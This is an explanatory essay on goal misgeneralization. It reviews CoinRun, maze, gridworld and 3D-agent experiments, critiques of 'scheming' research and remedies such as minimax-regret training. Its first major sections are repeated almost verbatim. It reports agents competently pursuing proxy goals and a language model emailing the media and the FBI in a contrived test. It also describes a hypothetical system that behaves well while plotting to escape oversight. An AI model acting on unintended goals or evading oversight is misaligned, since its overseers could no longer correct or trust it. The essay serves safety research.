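# What toy demonstrations of goal misgeneralization can and cannot show about large models

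## What did the toy experiments do, and what did they find?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine learning system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward it trained on was correct. Researchers first demonstrated it in 2021 and 2022, mostly in small agents playing simple video games, and those agents remain the standard examples.

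Nearly all of the systems in the toy experiments learned by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what the designers want. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Training covers only some of the situations an agent may meet, and a difference between those situations and later ones is called a distribution shift.

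Under a distribution shift, a policy may stop doing anything competent, for example by getting stuck in a corner, which is called capability misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, the policy stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. In specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, the agent scores well on a reward that was wrong or incomplete, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on a reward that was right.

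Goal misgeneralization usually results from a confound, a feature that always accompanies the right answer in training. The intended goal and a proxy goal then earn the same reward, so which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues used in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A program generates each new level. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and moving enemies in between. The level ends if the character touches a hazard or 1,000 time steps pass. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin.

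Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted CoinRun to test agents' goals. They trained agents on 100,000 levels of the unmodified game for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agents saw only the screen's pixels and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network to favor actions that turned out better than expected. The team then generated new levels with the coin in a random, reachable place.

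The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but they mostly ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level, where there was nothing to collect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues presented the expanded version of the paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, at the ICML conference in 2022. It distinguishes this behavior from a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's view.

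An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw count of coins proves little. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and supplied a baseline: a script that moves right, jumps right or moves down and right, at random. The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, and the small difference could easily come from its being better at staying alive. In one of their levels the agent jumps against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their figures do not line up with those of the original paper, whose authors used a different baseline.)

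Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind ran a neater control in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost exactly the same reward as before, so it was not looking for the coin. They also used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, which the original agents lacked, so the result is not specific to PPO.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of training levels, then tested them all with the coin always moved. They counted runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. At 2%, runs that reached the end without the coin had already fallen to roughly a third of their original rate. Agents also died or got stuck more often, so part of the change was a loss of competence.

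*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account that helps explain why as little as 2% can matter. Let α be the share of training levels in which following the proxy can reduce reward, with total reward per level scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the proxy but is otherwise optimal loses at most α reward per level on average. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within ε of the optimal average reward. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at the proxy policy. If α > ε, the proxy policy is no longer guaranteed to fall within that range, and reward can begin to push training away from it.

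An agent that runs right still hits about 55% of randomly placed coins, as in the baseline above. When only 2% of levels place the coin randomly, it therefore misses roughly 45% of the coins in those levels, which is less than 1% of the total available reward. That small loss was enough to change what most of the runs aimed at. The theorem shows that the proxy can survive when α is small, but not whether it will, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model inductive bias.

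Shah and colleagues fixed the problem in a similar way, by training agents with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level. These agents then collected coins anywhere. Both fixes are easy if someone already knows to vary the coin's position.

### What the network seemed to value

Before anyone had moved the coin, there seemed to be good evidence that a CoinRun agent was pursuing it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an agent trained on ordinary levels. Like the agents above, this one had a network with two outputs. The actor is the policy, which chooses the action. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out well, but the agent does not use it when choosing actions.

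Hilton's team used a technique called attribution to find which parts of the image raised or lowered the critic's estimated chance of success. They found an internal feature that responded to coins, and coins raised the estimate. In one case the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step.

The team that had moved the coins also tested the published agent that Hilton and colleagues had trained. In the altered levels, the agent ran to the end and ignored the coin unless they collided by accident. Before this test, it would have been natural to conclude that the agent was after the coin. Hilton and colleagues had trained it on the original version of the game, and the altered levels came from a slightly different, newer version. But it behaved like the agents trained on the newer version.

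The attribution was right in a limited sense. On ordinary levels a coin means that the end is a few steps away, so a feature that detects coins predicts success whether or not the agent is pursuing the coin itself. The yellow-brown shape also lay next to a wall. The interpretability work used the same kind of levels as training, so it had the same confound. Hilton and colleagues tested some of their conclusions by editing the network. When they blinded it to buzzsaws, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. They also ran this test for one kind of enemy, but not for coins.

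Koch and colleagues could separate the two explanations because the coin could be moved. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic had also learned a proxy.

The critic's proxy differed from the actor's, though. The team built levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor with the same preference would have stopped there or come back, but this one went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor's proxy is therefore better described as moving right and the critic's as getting to the wall, and neither matches the goal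 of getting the coin. Even a correct reading of a network's value estimate may not reveal what its policy will do.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In CoinRun, the proxy was moving right. The same team built a maze in which cheese always lay in the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the top right corner. They hypothesize that in both games the agent learns a policy such as "go right" because it is simple to express in actions. This explanation seems to me to fit the maze less well, because reaching a corner there takes many turns.

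## What did the toy experiments do, and what did they find?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine learning system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward it was trained on was correct. Researchers first demonstrated it in 2021 and 2022, mostly in small agents playing simple video games, and those agents remain the standard examples.

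Nearly all of the toy experiments used reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward when it does what the designers want. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Training covers only some of the situations an agent may meet, and a difference between the training situations and later ones is called a distribution shift.

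In capability misgeneralization, a policy stops acting competently under distribution shift, for example by getting stuck in a corner. In goal misgeneralization, the policy stays competent under the shift but pursues the wrong goal, so it scores badly even though the reward was correct. In specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, the agent scores well on a reward that was itself wrong or incomplete.

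Goal misgeneralization usually results from a confound, a feature that always accompanies the right answer in training. Pursuing a proxy goal then earns the same reward as pursuing the intended goal. Which goal the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favor one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A program generates each new level. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and moving enemies in between. The level ends if the character touches a hazard or if 1,000 time steps pass. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and gets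 no other reward.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun to test what goals agents learn. They trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that nudges a neural network toward actions that turned out better than expected. The team then generated new levels with the coin in a random, reachable place.

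The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but they mostly ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level, where there was nothing to collect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, ICML 2022), the expanded version of the same paper, distinguishes this from a capability failure in the same game, caused by changing the contrast of the agent's view.

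An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw count of coins proves little. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and supplied a baseline: a script that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, and the small difference could easily come from its being better at staying alive. In one of their levels the agent jumps against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their figures do not line up with those of the original paper, whose authors used a different baseline.)

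Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind ran a neater control in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost exactly the same reward as before, which shows that it was not looking for the coin. They also used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, which the original agents lacked, so the result is not specific to PPO.

Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of training levels, then tested them all with the coin moved in every level. They counted runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. At 2%, agents reached the end without the coin only about a third as often as they originally had. But they also died or got stuck more often, so part of the drop came from a loss of competence.

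*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal account that helps explain why 2% matters so much. Let α be the share of training levels in which following the proxy can reduce reward, with total reward per level scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops somewhere within ε of it. If α ≤ ε, the proxy policy is within that range, and training may stop there. If α > ε, the proxy policy may fall outside the range, and reward can begin to steer training away from it.

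An agent that runs right and still hits about 55% of randomly placed coins, as in the baseline above, misses the other 45%. Because coins are randomly placed in only 2% of levels, it loses roughly 0.9% of the available reward. Even this small penalty went a long way toward removing the failure. The theorem establishes only that the proxy can survive when α is small, not that it will, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model inductive bias.

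Shah and colleagues found a similar fix. Agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Both fixes are easy to apply if someone already knows to vary the coin's position.

### What the network seemed to value

Before anyone had moved the coin, there seemed to be good evidence that a CoinRun agent had learned to pursue it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an agent trained on ordinary levels. The agent's network, like those of the Koch team's agents, had two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy and chooses the action. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out well, but the agent does not use it to choose actions.

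Hilton's team used a technique called attribution to trace the critic's estimate back to the parts of the image that raised or lowered it. They found an internal feature that responded to coins, and coins raised the estimate. In one case the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one time step.

The team that had moved the coins then ran Hilton and colleagues' published agent in the altered levels. It ran to the end and ignored the coin unless it bumped into it by accident, although one could reasonably have concluded beforehand that it was after the coin. Hilton and colleagues had trained the agent on the original version of the game, and the altered levels came from a slightly different, newer version, but its behavior matched that of agents trained on the newer version.

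The attribution could correctly link coins to predicted success even if the agent had no use for the coin itself, because on ordinary levels a coin means that the end is a few steps away. The yellow-brown shape also lay next to a wall. The interpretability work used the same kind of levels as training, so it had the same confound. Hilton and colleagues did test some of their conclusions by intervention. When they edited the network to blind it to buzzsaws, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. They also ran this test for one kind of enemy, but not for coins.

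Because the coin could be moved, Koch and colleagues could test the effects of the coin and the end of the level separately. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic had also learned a proxy.

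The critic learned a different proxy from the actor's. The team built levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. The critic's value estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. If the actor had shared that preference, it would have stopped there or come back, but it went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So "move right" describes the actor's proxy and "get to the wall" describes the critic's, and neither matches the intended goal of getting the coin. Even a correct reading of a network's value estimate may therefore not reveal what its policy will do.

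### Mazes, keys and chests

In CoinRun, the proxy was moving in one direction. The same team also trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the top right corner. They hypothesize that the agents in both games learned the proxy because it is simple to express in actions. That explanation fits CoinRun well but the maze less well, because reaching a corner of a maze takes many turns.

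A second maze experiment removed position as a factor. The agent trained to reach a yellow line placed at random, then at test had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n=102). In an earlier version with other shapes, the agent also favored color. Training never separated color from shape, so neither choice is a mistake according to the training reward.

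*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up that trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze, attributes the preference for color to the way agents learn to detect the target through one color channel of the image. The choice of channel is arbitrary. Changing only the random seed could alter the preference, and some outliers appeared only about once in 500 agents. A preference observed in one trained agent may therefore reflect an accident of that training run as much as any general bias of the method.

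Keys and Chests is the only experiment in this group without a perfect proxy. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using one to open each chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent that collected every key did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in a corner of the screen. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it encountered them more often than reward, which gave the learning algorithm more to learn from.

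### Shields, trees and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues wanted examples in which the shift was caused by something other than an experimenter moving the prize. In their Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid, the agent gets a reward of +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. A shield gives no reward, but it destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The best policy is to go for shields while there are monsters around and for apples once the monsters are gone.

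The team trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, the agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. The effect was partial, with behavior somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended goal. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had seen boards without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. Even the short episodes contained the information needed to learn the intended goal, since the agent ate some apples and never earned reward for a shield, but training put little pressure on it to use that information.

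In Tree Gridworld, the agent learns continuously, with no resets or separate test, and earns +1 for each tree it chops. The chance of a new tree appearing depends on how many are standing: about 29% with nine trees, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. Early on, the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster is always an improvement. Once it becomes skilled, it chops down every tree and earns close to nothing for a long stretch before it learns to leave trees alone when few remain. When the team set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the forest never came back. Of these experiments, this one fits goal misgeneralization least well, because one could also describe the agent as not having finished learning. But it adds an example of a distribution shift caused by the agent's own growing competence.

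The 3D example uses an agent that an earlier DeepMind project had trained to learn by watching others. The agent must visit colored spheres in an order it does not know in advance, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often accompanied it, visited the spheres correctly, and dropped out at a random point. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order once the bot had gone.

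At test time, the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert" partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, avoiding obstacles competently while accumulating penalties, and scored far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent observed its past reward, so it could have detected that the partner was unreliable, but checking for this had never been useful in training. Training also included a side task of predicting the partner's location, although following the partner earned no reward in itself. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and the agent lost much less reward than when it followed the anti-expert.

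In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), a summary for a general audience, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues describe the 3D case as behavior they had not designed. By contrast, Koch and colleagues altered all their environments to bring out the failure, and the DeepMind group built both gridworlds and a small arithmetic test of the language model Gopher for the same purpose. The group's only other candidate for an undesigned failure is an answer by the language model InstructGPT, which they list as merely possible. Even in the 3D case, the failure showed only once somebody had built an anti-expert, but the training was for another purpose. Accordingly, the anti-expert videos on the companion site, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, are all randomly chosen, while the main clips for CoinRun and Monster Gridworld are cherry-picked, with random ones alongside.

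### Two definitions

The word "goal" needs to be used carefully, since one can describe even a thermostat as wanting things. Both teams borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. Neither team assumes that an agent represents a goal internally.

The 2022 version of the Koch team's paper defines goal misgeneralization precisely, using a method called agents and devices. The method compares how well two hypotheses explain a recorded path. On the agent hypothesis, the path comes from something pursuing one of a list of possible goals, with some random slips. On the device hypothesis, it comes from a fixed table of reactions to what is directly in front, such as "wall ahead, turn left". Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy earns little reward under a shift and the agent hypothesis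 still explains its behavior better.

Koch and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the path when the path led to the goal in its usual place, to a moved goal, or to the old place after the goal had moved. For a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. The method therefore distinguished a wrong goal from lost competence. But the team scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained agents, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun itself, the conclusion that the agent has a goal is based on watching it play.

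Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally define a system as capable if a little tuning, relative to learning from scratch, would get it to do the task well. Without this condition, an agent that fell back on an easier goal because it lacked the skill for the intended one would count as having the wrong goal.

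The best evidence on whether the CoinRun agent already had the skill to get the coin comes from a method that Armstrong and colleagues promoted as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. Their agent inferred two candidate rewards from unlabeled test levels, and a human picked the right one. The agent then trained on that reward for 100,000 steps, compared with the 200 million steps of the standard agent's original training. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for coins that the standard agent had left behind. This is well short of mastery, but it suggests that the agent had most of the necessary skill before the extra training.

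## What can an experiment that was built to fail establish?

One counterexample refutes a claim about all cases. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin even though their training reward was correct, so a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues conclude only that optimizing a reward is "not enough to guarantee" that the trained system will pursue it.

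Their experiments also count against the hopeful idea that enough variety in training will make an agent learn the intended goal. CoinRun comes from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels so that agents have to learn general skills instead of memorizing routes. Training on 100,000 levels did produce general skills, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so the variety in gaps and enemies did not train the agents to pursue the coin rather than the wall.

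People working on AI safety had discussed the problem since at least 2016, and many of them thought it obvious. The CoinRun team wanted to convince other machine-learning researchers that it was real, much as a well-known clip of a boat-racing agent had drawn attention to faulty rewards. A video of an agent jumping past a coin is close to the best evidence possible for that purpose.

### How often does it happen?

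Such a video doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice, because they designed many of them to display it.

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization: training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They expect both conditions to hold for almost every real-world problem, but stress that they are not sufficient. When both hold, whether the failure occurs depends mostly on inductive bias, which nobody can yet predict well.

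It would help to know how hard the researchers had to look for these failures. Rohin Shah later described from memory how much work the DeepMind examples had taken. The 3D agent needed no adjustment, and the arithmetic test of the language model Gopher worked immediately. Monster Gridworld needed a lot of adjustment, although the team knew from the start which mechanism it wanted to show. In one early version the agent dodged the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In another, the agent never learned to plan a path. Tree Gridworld began as a version of the monster game with continual learning, but the agent typically failed to learn even to collect shields. After quite a while the team removed the shields, and the simpler game soon worked.

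Many other ideas never reached the paper. One was that a language model that summarizes news might learn to value stating real-world facts, and would then invent some when given an essay that contained none. The model did sometimes make facts up, but the team dropped the example because overall the model seemed to be behaving strangely rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Some of this tuning is justified, because an agent that wanders aimlessly cannot exhibit goal misgeneralization and the team had to make it competent first. The discarded ideas are a bigger problem for estimating the rate of goal misgeneralization, because nobody published a count of them.

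The number of designs a team tries matters because each additional design raises the chance of seeing at least one failure. If each design has the same chance p of producing the failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n designs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares this chance when the failure is rare (p = 1%) and when it is common (p = 20%).

| Designs tried | Chance of at least one failure if p = 1% | Chance if p = 20% | Ratio |
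|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 20 | 18% | 99% | 5.4 |
| 200 | 87% | nearly 100% | 1.15 |

If a reader starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely and learns only that a team found at least one failure, the reader's confidence that the failure is common should depend on how many designs the team tried. It should be about 95% after one design, 84% after 20, and 54% after 200, barely above the initial 50%. Reporting the number of failures restores most of the information. Four failures in 20 designs would be over 5,000 times as likely in the world where the failure is common as in the other.

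Even a full count of attempts would measure only how often people find the failure when they go looking for it, since teams choose designs that they expect to fail and learn from each attempt. Shah and colleagues propose a more relevant measurement, which is to take the features that stayed fixed throughout training, vary them at test time, and record what fraction cause goal misgeneralization.

The maze with the yellow line shows that a single result can mislead, even about other small agents. Langosco's team had found that the agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and so preferred color to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in the original setup, shrinking the image for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. Its experiments used redrawn objects and 100 agents that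 differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in their own mazes and found that shape tended to matter more than color. The earlier finding was correct for the agents in the earlier experiment, but it is not a general rule, even for small agents in mazes.

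The CoinRun result has held up better, since other teams reproduced it, one with a different learning algorithm. The maze agent's corner-seeking was also fairly robust. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents improved but kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

### From one demonstration to other systems

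*What can be learned from scary demos?*, a 2025 hackathon write-up, distinguishes two inferences people draw from alarming demonstrations. One is that similar situations will arise in real use and end the same way. The other is that the demonstration reveals something about the training process that could make other models, including future ones, misbehave in quite different situations. Both inferences are stronger when the test situation is less weird.

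*What can be learned from scary demos?* examines a case in which Claude Opus 4, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes emailed the media and the FBI when researchers asked it to write audit logs about a company's internal documents. The whistleblowing disappeared after researchers made the setup slightly more natural by merging two software tools into one and deleting a sentence that told the model to decide for itself when and how to use its tools. Heavy hints alone did not explain the original behavior, because the models almost never took an equally heavy hint to start up a paperclip factory. The write-up concludes that the demonstration is very weak evidence about similar situations and slightly better, but still weak, evidence about training.

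The CoinRun experiment is almost no use for predicting what will happen in similar situations, since nobody will deploy an agent to collect coins in a video game. Its value depends on what we can infer from it about the training process. One conclusion applies to any learning system: if two goals earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward must determine which one the system learns. But that follows from the definitions, and the experiment only illustrates it. Which goal the system learns depends on the particular kind of network and training, and there is no general reason to expect the same result in other systems.

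Toy agents have one advantage over language models in contrived experiments. Language models are trained on many stories about misbehaving machines, and a contrived prompt may cue a model to continue one. Moving the coin in CoinRun can't reveal to the agent what the experimenters hope to see, because the agent isn't trained on text.

Some researchers call this a "demo paper", meaning an experiment that shows a worrying behavior can occur. The setup is typically complicated, and readers must judge whether it is realistic enough. People who already expect disaster from AI tend to find such papers convincing, while others tend to find the setup too artificial. CoinRun fits the label only in part because, although it is artificial, the experimenters changed one thing and could measure the result.

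Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a harsher critique in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as evidence of real language, but they had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

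Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in much of the scheming literature: anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions, vague theory and overly free attribution of beliefs and desires. They also respond to the defense that anecdotes are good enough when the concern is the worst case. If a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, they argue, we can't tell cheating from a mistake without knowing whether it happens repeatedly.

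They criticize studies of language models, but they cite goal misgeneralization as one reason to think that scheming is possible in principle. The CoinRun work does rather well by their standards. The failure is repeatable, the original paper estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it anyway, and a later team added another baseline, a script that ignores the coin. Their complaint about wording is harder to dismiss, because the phenomenon is defined in terms of a "goal".

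### Are these goals at all?

The definitions of a goal in use are behavioral. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if it achieves a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task without further tuning. Under this definition, a system's goal depends partly on the setting, so the system may have no single "real" goal.

Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", which occurs when a trained system itself searches for actions that serve an objective it represents internally. A fixed habit of moving right and jumping over things would explain the CoinRun videos just as well as such a search. The most alarming case Shah and colleagues describe is a system that has an undesired goal, knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, and therefore behaves well while plotting to escape oversight. Such a system has to reason about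 its goal and its overseers, and the toy agents give no evidence that training produces anything like it.

Some evidence suggests that agents learn more than a single habit. Brown and Young trained each agent to reach one kind of object, or two kinds in succession, and then offered it pairs drawn from 24 objects, most of which had never been its target. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. They then used three quarters of the pairs to give each object an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. The scores predicted, with 89.73% accuracy, which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair.

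Nothing in training required the agents' choices to form a consistent ranking, so the fact that they did is a real finding. It means that describing the agents as having preferences helps predict what they will choose. It does not show that the agents plan, because a detector that responds more strongly to crosses than to rings could also produce a ranking.

Some critics object that the examples are failures of capability, because the environment changes suddenly and the agent has no means of adapting. In Tree Gridworld, where the agent can keep learning, it does eventually learn to leave enough trees standing. Shah's team replies by pointing to the capability condition in their definition, which is meant to exclude cases where the agent is merely incapable.

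For CoinRun this reply is fairly convincing, because the agent needed little extra training before it turned back for coins. It is less convincing for the 3D agent that followed a bad guide. Shah and colleagues say this agent's capabilities include moving through the environment and imitating another agent. But to do well with a bad guide, it would have to notice the penalties and explore until it found the right order, which is a different skill. The agent could see its penalties, but that does not establish that it could have used them.

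The dispute is partly about words, but the failures differ in how much harm they do. The 3D agent lost far more by capably following the bad guide than by getting stuck, so its retained skill made the failure worse.

### Toys as test beds for remedies

Toy environments are better suited to testing remedies for goal misgeneralization than to estimating how often it occurs. The experimenters know both the intended goal and the proxy, and can generate as many situations as they like in which the two call for different behavior.

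Armstrong and colleagues used CoinRun to test ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Their agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward, mostly heading right, and saved the images it saw in the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each.

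That choice, followed by some further training, produced the agent that got 71.70% of the coins. A "prudent" version, which had no human help and pursued the average of the two candidate rewards, got 65.42%, while the standard agent got 59.13%. The gain is real, but the better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the claim to have shown the problem is solvable goes too far. The test covered only one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out why it succeeded. ACE also needed images from levels where the coin was away from the wall, which a designer who has not thought of moving the coin may not have.

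Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to make training find those levels by itself. Their method relies on regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns on a level and the most that any policy could earn there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the policy, θ is the level and V is the expected reward. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training minimizes the policy's regret when an adversary picks levels to maximize that regret.

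Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, but the cheese is elsewhere in 0.1% of training levels. If the mouse loses the full reward of 1 in those levels, its average loss in ordinary training is only 0.001, which is easy to miss. An adversary that chose only those levels would raise the average loss to 1. The team proved that, when the policy can observe the whole level, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε on average under any mix of levels the adversary can choose. A policy that loses more than ε under any such mix by pursuing a proxy is therefore not within ε of the optimum.

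The experiments used three small gridworlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. The team varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal differed. With ordinary training, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to stop agents from pursuing the proxy. The 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

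The practical versions of the adversary store and replay levels with high regret, and the more advanced version also makes small edits to them. In the corner maze, every version produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The best combination, editing plus an exact calculation of regret, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of such levels the team tested, down to one in 100,000.

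Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can work out the best possible score on each level, which is usually feasible only in toy environments. A more realistic method uses the highest score the agent has achieved on the level instead. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom got a high score by luck on levels with few chests, so this method underestimated the regret on those levels and the adversary neglected them, although they were the levels that mattered. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training. When no training level separated the goals, minimax-regret training could succeed only if the edits could create one that did.

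The method also assumes that the reward is still correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds. This is trivially true in a maze with cheese, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. If so, the method would train the agent on the designers' mistakes.

Brown and Young instead try to predict what an agent will pursue from its training history. Their model uses a few numbers to represent how much the agent values features such as a color or a shape, and simulates how each stage of training would change them. Values from an early stage often survive later training on a different target, and reversing the order of two stages can change the final preferences, so the model has to account for both effects. It predicts the agents' choices well, even for types of training history that it was not fitted to, though so far only in mazes with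 colored shapes.

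## Which differences between game-playing agents and language models matter?

People who expect goal misgeneralization in large models and people who doubt it mostly agree about what happened in CoinRun, but they disagree about which features of the agents caused it and whether a language model shares those features.

### Prior knowledge

A CoinRun agent starts training with random weights and no concept of a coin. Nobody tells it that the goal is to get the coin, so it has only the reward to learn from. A language model has already learned to predict large amounts of human text in pretraining, so it has some idea of what a coin is and why somebody might want one. A person can therefore ask it to get the coin. That request can distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level, which the reward in CoinRun's training could not do.

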